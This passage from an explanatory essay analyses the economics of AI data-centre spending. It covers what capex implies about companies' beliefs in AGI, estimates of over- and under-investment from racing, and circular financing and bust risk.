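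A company with more cash than good investments may accept a lower return. If the five companies lowered their required return from 15% to 10%, they would want 22% more capital at any level of productivity, and the implied boom would shrink from 2.7 to 2.2. This explanation for the spending was more convincing in 2024, when they had plenty of spare cash, than it is in late 2026, when several are borrowing heavily.

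Tax rules have probably had a smaller effect. Since 2025, US companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year. Compared with spreading the deduction evenly over five years, this lowers the user cost by about 4% at a 21% tax rate and a 10% required return. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies would respond by holding about 6% more equipment, far less than a 2.7-fold expansion.

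Managers' own interests are harder to measure. Managers may want to run a larger company, or may think missing the AI boom would damage their careers more than making the same mistake as everyone else. They may also expect the government to rescue them. However, Wachter and Wachter mention that cautious managers may invest too little.

In a Capitol Forum interview, a listener asked Jessica Wachter whether companies really invest rationally. She replied that America's largest firms have allocated capital quite successfully over the past 20 years. The interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed, arguing that they had grown largely by buying competitors and citing Meta's spending on the metaverse as a failure. These companies have never before invested on this scale, so neither their past successes nor their failures are much evidence about the present boom.

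### Capex as evidence about when AGI will arrive

Some people see the scale of AI spending as evidence that insiders expect AGI soon. But very different beliefs can justify the same capital stock. In Wachter and Wachter's model, each row of this table leads companies to want 2.7 times as much capital as before:

| Gain in productivity that has already happened | Chance of a further jump next year | Size of that jump |
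|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | none | – |
| 1.9-fold | 50% | 1.9-fold |
| none | 50% | 4.9-fold |
| none | 15% | 19-fold |

In the first row, nobody expects AI to improve further. The last jump is closer to what people usually mean by AGI. Wachter and Wachter calculate that Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would require the AI sector's output to grow about 22-fold after 2027. The last two rows leave out the revenue AI already earns, so they aren't realistic on their own. But mixtures of the four rows would fit total capex equally well.

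The model does suggest an upper limit on how confident companies are. If they gave the 19-fold jump a 50% chance of happening next year, they would want $5.2 trillion of capital, three times what Wachter and Wachter infer. But this limit is weak too, because nobody could build that much in a few years. A company sure of AGI might spend only as much as lenders and chip suppliers allowed.

Capex is especially weak evidence of what companies believe about distant dates. In the basic model, companies can adjust their capital freely each year, so this year's investment depends only on the chance of a boom next year. Real data centres take a year or two to build and their chips last perhaps six years, so beliefs about the next several years matter too. But a company certain that AGI would arrive in 2040 would have little reason to order more chips today than one that thought AGI would never arrive.

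*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats capital spending as an implicit forecast and gives it some weight because the companies are risking their own money. No earlier AI boom came close to the scale of current spending. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

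Sarma and colleagues also give three reasons for caution. The companies that spend the most often make the boldest predictions, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the predictions. A company may also invest because it fears that a rival could reach AGI first, even if it doesn't think AGI is close. And the largest technology companies have few other investments that look as attractive. Their first point also applies to outside forecasters. If forecasters shorten their timelines because capex is rising, and investors then provide more money because timelines are shorter, the same evidence gets counted twice.

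A company's spending also depends on what it can afford, which makes it a weaker guide to the company's beliefs. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, one of the shortest timelines of any major developer. Yet because its CEO, Dario Amodei, worried about bankruptcy, it ordered too little computing power and ran short in 2026. Oracle, which mostly rents its data centres to others, can justify building them with signed contracts, without any view about AGI.

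Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030. The observer thinks there was a 90% chance of this much investment if AGI will arrive by then, and still a 60% chance if it won't, because AI is already useful and companies are afraid of falling behind. By Bayes' rule, the spending should raise the observer's estimate from 20% to only 27%.

What companies buy may be better evidence of their beliefs than how much they spend. A lab that expected AGI within two years would pay a great deal for early delivery and care little whether its data centres would still be useful in ten years. It might also turn away paying customers to free up chips for research. Research spending alone is weaker evidence, since a lab needs better models to keep its customers even if AGI is decades away. Long leases are also ambiguous, because a lab may sign one only to get scarce capacity sooner.

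## How much of the spending comes from the race itself

A company might build data centres because it expects AI to earn a great deal, or because it fears losing customers to a rival that builds first. To separate these motives, we would need to know what the same companies would spend if they had no rivals. Two papers from 2026 come close to answering this but seem to contradict each other, since one finds that companies invest too much and the other that they invest too little.

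### An estimate of over-investment

In the BIS working paper on the AI boom, Rungcharoenkitkul models a contest over time in which firms invest in the hope of winning one of a few dominant positions. Each firm counts revenue taken from rivals as part of its return, like the two cloud companies in the first section, so the firms together invest more than the technology's returns to society justify.

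Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Where demand is less elastic, they invest about three times as much.

If firms invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their spending is excess. If that ratio applied to 2026 alone, the race would account for about $270 billion of the five hyperscalers' $815 billion in spending. At a ratio of three, it would account for about $540 billion.

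If customers buy little more when prices fall, extra data centres bring in little new revenue, so most of what a company gains by building comes from its rivals. The two cloud companies face a demand elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%, and they build 2.25 times the capital that would maximise their joint profit. The ratio would be about 2.8 with an elasticity of 1.5 and about 1.9 with an elasticity of 4. This example is much simpler than the BIS model, but in both, the ratio rises as demand becomes less elastic.

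The working paper calls its benchmark the socially efficient level. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), which presents results from the same model, measures the sector's surplus as revenue minus capex and debt service. That measure leaves out whatever customers gain beyond what they pay. If the ratio of 1.5 uses the same measure, its benchmark is closer to the level of spending that maximises joint profit than to the level that maximises everyone's welfare.

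### Why a larger race makes a bust more likely

The annual report compares a scenario in which AI delivers all the revenue firms hoped for with one in which productivity is 50% lower and part of the financing unwinds. As competition pushes capex up, the sector's surplus falls, and it can become negative in the second scenario. The report considers total spending of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, a range that includes the $3–4 trillion projected by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

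An example shows why. Suppose an industry that invests $K trillion expects $2√K trillion in revenue after running costs, discounted to today. Investing $1 trillion would maximise joint profit. The firms have $0.5 trillion in cash and borrow the rest. Actual revenue is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the expected amount. The example ignores interest.

| Investment | Expected profit | Profit if revenue is half the expected amount | Debt | Chance that revenue won't cover the debt |
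|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | zero | $0.5 trillion | 12.5% |
| $1.5 trillion | $0.95 trillion | −$0.28 trillion | $1 trillion | 20% |
| $3 trillion | $0.46 trillion | −$1.27 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 36% |

Investing 1.5 times the best amount lowers the industry's expected profit by only 5%, but it doubles the debt and makes default considerably more likely. So moderate over-investment may do more harm by making firms financially fragile than by wasting money. A default wouldn't prove that firms had over-invested, since even the best amount carries a 12.5% risk of default.

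Firms that commit early to gain a head start make the problem worse, because they give up the chance to build less if the technology disappoints. In the example, an industry that knew in advance that revenue would be half the expected amount would invest $0.25 trillion and earn a profit of $0.25 trillion. One that had already committed $1.5 trillion would lose $0.28 trillion. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the rush to commit makes a bust more likely, and that only strong productivity from the technology can sustain the boom.

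Shortages can have a similar effect. The BIS warns that companies short of electricity or chips may sign long contracts to secure future supply, which would leave them with larger bills if demand turned out lower than expected.

Once a bust begins, companies may have to sell equipment to repay their debts. AI chips have few other uses, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which are probably in financial trouble too. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1992 why this makes specialised assets sell for less than they are worth in their best use.

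The losses grow with debt. Suppose a company has $100 billion of chips, and its lenders limit its debt to 60% of their value. If it has borrowed the full $60 billion and chip prices fall by 10%, it must sell $15 billion of chips to get back to the limit. If both its debt and the limit were 30%, it would need to sell only about $4 billion. Forced sales push prices down further, which may force other companies to sell as well.

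### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys shares in an AI lab or a neocloud, which in return promises to buy the investor's chips or computing power. In the best-known example, Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to fill the new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. According to the Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia".

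The Irish Times' *OpenAI's network of deals is propping up the AI boom* (2025) reports that Nvidia had also invested in CoreWeave, which borrowed against Nvidia's chips to supply OpenAI with computing power. It also reports that Oracle's market value had risen because investors expected it to host OpenAI's data centres.

Such a deal can be legitimate. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends the money on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect paid $3 billion for $10 billion of shares, which is a good trade if the lab does well. But its sales figures include $10 billion that it supplied itself. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses the value of its shares and a customer.

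Circular financing also lets a lab spend more than its revenue or outside investors would support, which intensifies the race. In Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis of the financial network, one firm's failure can spread to others, especially when a few firms account for most of the links.

Guarantees carry the same risk. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (August 2026) discussed reports that Nvidia might guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to, probably while its own chip sales were falling.

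*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) warns that press totals of $800 billion or more combine signed contracts with letters of intent, which carry much less legal weight. Takshashila reports a narrower estimate from Goldman Sachs that circular arrangements could represent up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue. By that measure, most of Nvidia's sales don't depend on its own investments, though many depend on the same few buyers.

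The BIS believes circular deals make up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and future revenue, but says that companies disclose little about their terms. It also sees a risk that borrowers may pledge the same asset as collateral for more than one loan. For example, a $10 billion data centre can't fully secure two $8 billion loans.

The BIS has become more worried. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* described the risks to financial stability as moderate. By mid-2026, its annual report noted that the cost of insuring some AI firms' debt had begun to rise. Funds that lend directly to companies had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. The contractors that build data centres also have weak balance sheets, so they could fail if hyperscalers cut back.

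A bust in the United States might not stop investment everywhere. *Memory Scarcity* argues that Chinese state support would let companies there keep building when Western companies lost access to money. This probably overstates the difference, since Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies and must also consider their shareholders. But if the argument is even partly right, American companies would cut back just as their foreign competition was growing.

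### An estimate of under-investment

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of the OpenRouter marketplace showed how quickly AI models lose revenue, also asked whether labs improve their models enough. A lab deciding how much to spend on a better model ignores two effects on others. Its rivals lose profit when their customers switch, which economists call business stealing. Customers gain, because the better model is worth more to them than the extra they pay.

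To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues estimated how customers choose between models. They used about 11,000 weekly observations of 261 paid model versions from February 2024 to May 2026, and related each version's market share to its capability, price, speed and other features. An improvement equal to about a year of frontier progress multiplies a version's share by about 15.

They assume that customers' choices follow a logit model, in which an improved product attracts customers from all the alternatives in proportion to their market shares. In their calibration, three leading labs each have 27% of the market, and the remaining 19% goes to an "outside option" of free, open or minor models. If one lab improves its model, 54 of every 73 customers it attracts come from the other two labs and 19 from the outside option.

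With logit demand and profit-maximising prices, customers' unpaid gain from a small improvement equals the lab's profit on all 73 customers it gains. Rivals lose profit only on the 54 of them who switched from a rival, so business stealing offsets 54/73, or 74%, of customers' unpaid gain. Because the gain exceeds rivals' loss, society should value the improvement more than the lab does. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 17%.

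The conclusion follows partly from the assumptions, because in this version of the model business stealing is always smaller than customers' unpaid gain as long as anyone uses the outside option. The data determine only how much smaller it is. When Zhang and colleagues use other estimates of customers' sensitivity to price, and profit margins of 40% to 80%, business stealing ranges from 15% to 89% of the unpaid gain. None of the estimates of price sensitivity comes from an experiment that changed prices at random, and the true figure could lie outside this range.

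Better open models would strengthen the case that labs invest too little, because a lab that improved its product would attract more customers from the outside option and fewer from its rivals. The gap between the best open model and the frontier has roughly halved since early 2024. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this narrowing would lower the ratio from 74% to 51%.

### When rivals respond

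The 74% figure assumes that rivals don't change their investment in response. Zhang and colleagues relax this assumption in a separate model in which two labs decide each month whether to pay for a new release. The table shows how often each lab releases a model under competition, under a cartel that maximises joint profit, and under a planner who also counts customers' gains. The last column shows results for customers who are more sensitive to price, so each improvement is worth less to them in money.

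| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's yearly revenue | Cartel | Competing labs | Planner | Planner, with price-sensitive customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 a year | 6 a year | 12 a year | 12 a year |
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.4 |

Competing labs release models 9% to 50% more often than a cartel would, but still less often than the planner would want. For costs between 1% and 3%, the labs' best responses keep cycling, so the model gives no firm prediction of how often they would release.

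The demand estimates also suggest how much pressure the leading labs put on one another to keep up. If one leading lab stopped improving its models while the others continued, it would lose market share at a rate of about 87% a year. If all the leading labs stopped together, each would lose share to open models at about 41% a year. The difference between those rates is the pressure that comes from the other leading labs.

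A small lead also brings a large reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, a lab that moves three or four months ahead of two equal rivals raises its share from 27% to 46%, while one that falls equally far behind drops to 14%. The other labs still keep some share, as in a winner-take-most contest. Customers who find it harder to switch than OpenRouter's customers do would respond less, at least at first.

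### How both estimates could be right

As with the GATE model, much of the disagreement comes from whose gains count. The two cloud companies in the first section hold $225 billion of capital. At that level, customers pay 40 cents a year for the services of each dollar of capital, which costs the companies 30 cents a year to hold. If the revenue curve reflects what customers are willing to pay, the best amount for companies and customers together is $400 billion, where the price has fallen to 30 cents. The companies' investment is little more than half of that, even though it is more than twice the amount that would maximize their combined profit.

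A fiercer race couldn't make the companies spend more than $400 billion unless they expected to lose money, because at that level the price only just covers the cost. Any over-investment relative to the broader benchmark must therefore have another cause. Rival labs might duplicate each other's research, managers might expect too much from AI, or lenders and suppliers might bear losses that the companies ignore.

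The papers also study different assets. Zhang and colleagues consider improvements to AI models, and in their main examples a new release costs at most a few percent of the market's yearly revenue. The data centres in the BIS model cost several times what AI infrastructure now earns in a year, and companies increasingly borrow to build them. An industry could therefore build too many data centres while doing too little research on better AI models.

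Zhang and colleagues also leave out bankruptcy, fire sales and contagion, which Rungcharoenkitkul includes. These could do serious damage even if customers benefited from the extra capacity. Customers might keep some of the benefit after a bust, as they did with fibre-optic cable, but it would be short-lived for chips that lose much of their value within a few years.

### What rivalry does to estimates of beliefs

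Wachter and Wachter's estimate of a 2.7-fold productivity gain leaves out rivalry, so it may be too high. If the race makes companies want 1.5 times as much capital as they otherwise would, the implied gain falls to 2.7/1.5, or about 1.8-fold. The corresponding gain in total factor productivity falls from 93% to about 48%.

This is an illustration rather than a corrected estimate. It assumes companies can adjust their capital immediately and at no extra cost. The ratio of 1.5 also compares actual investment with Rungcharoenkitkul's efficient level, which may differ from what the firms in Wachter and Wachter's model would choose.

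The correction also depends on how much rivalry there was before the boom. Wachter and Wachter compare capital now with capital in 2022, so only a change in the strength of the race affects their result:

| Effect of rivalry on capital in 2022 | Effect now | Implied productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2.7-fold |
| none | 1.5 times as much | 1.8-fold |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 2.7-fold |
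| 1.5 times as much | 3 times as much | 1.3-fold |
| none | 3 times as much | 0.9-fold |

The last row implies that AI has become less productive since 2022, which is plainly wrong, so the larger BIS ratio can't apply to all the growth since then. Cloud companies were already competing hard in 2022, which suggests that the right correction is smaller than the one in the second row. But the race to AGI has become much more intense since ChatGPT appeared late that year.

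### What executives say

Several executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly if superintelligence arrived early.

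Pichai and Zuckerberg were both weighing a shortage against a surplus, as in the newsvendor problem. Pichai's point was that a surplus could be put to other uses, which would make it less costly even if Alphabet had no rivals. Zuckerberg worried about being unprepared for a sudden jump in what AI can do, which is closer to a race for a prize. Dario Amodei warned that a company could go bankrupt by buying too much, which shows that executives in the same race can disagree about which mistake is worse.

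Such statements are weak evidence, because executives make them while asking shareholders to accept heavy spending. Fear of a rival may be easier to defend than a precise revenue forecast, and it is hard to disprove. Internal budget documents would be more informative.

Wang and Chen describe hyperscalers' capex as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs. They point out that defensive investment can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return. A single company's accounts may not show how much of its investment is defensive, because they record revenue taken from a rival the same way as new revenue.

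### Do companies respond to each other's capex?

All five hyperscalers have raised their spending sharply since 2023, but this does not by itself show that they were trying to outspend each other. They all received the same news about better models and growing demand, so they might have spent more even if they had ignored each other. They may also have raised their budgets together because the prize had grown, as in the contest models. A company may even copy a rival because it thinks the rival knows something about demand.

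In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model priced at roughly a tenth of what established labs charged. The four largest US cloud providers still planned about $325 billion in capital spending that year, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. They might have raced harder because a new rival was close to the frontier, or they might have expected lower prices to bring in many more customers.

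Events that affect only one company would be more useful, such as Microsoft's cut to its guidance in October 2026, which came from late deliveries rather than weaker demand. Amazon and Alphabet had raised their guidance since the spring, but rising prices and growing demand could explain that too. A better test would collect many local delays, such as refused permits and late power connections, and check whether rivals changed their orders soon afterwards.

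Even that test would need care, because when Microsoft runs short of capacity, some of its customers go to Amazon, which then has an ordinary commercial reason to build. To find a race motive, researchers would have to look for a response from Amazon that is larger than the added customers could explain, or a response in research spending rather than in capacity to serve customers.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

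Gradual revenue, a contest and real options can all lead to heavy spending today. They make different predictions about what companies would do next if something changed:

| Change | If companies build for gradual revenue | If companies compete for a prize | If companies are buying options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue falls over the next few years, but the prize from AGI looks the same | They cut capex quickly | They change little while they can still raise money | They delay construction but keep land and power rights |
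| One of three equal labs leaves | The others build to serve its customers, so total spending changes little | Each survivor spends more, but total spending falls | The survivors can afford to wait longer |
| Forecasts become more uncertain around the same average | They change little | They change little | They build less now but pay more for the right to build later |
| One lab takes a lead that its rivals can't close | Each keeps building for its own customers | The others cut research, and the leader may then slow down too | The others wait to see whether the leader's investment pays off |

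The first row may be the easiest to observe, because revenue forecasts change often. If a company's forecast fell and it cut the capacity it rents to customers but kept its research budget, it would probably be pursuing a prize. If it cut both, it would look more like an ordinary business, unless its lenders had forced the cuts.

Events like the one in the second row are rarer, but they test the effect of rivalry more directly. Researchers would have to include the departing lab's budget, because counting only the survivors' budgets would make the race appear to have intensified. A merger between labs would be a similar test if researchers could see how much computing power each lab had ordered before the deal.

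Different parts of one company's budget may fit different explanations. Microsoft kept its land in Ohio when it paused construction there, which suggests it valued the option to build later. Oracle's signed contracts better fit an expectation of gradual revenue, while the reason Zuckerberg has given for Meta's spending is closer to competing for a prize. A test that used only total capex would mix these motives, so researchers would need companies to report separately what they spend on land and power, on capacity customers have already ordered, and on research.
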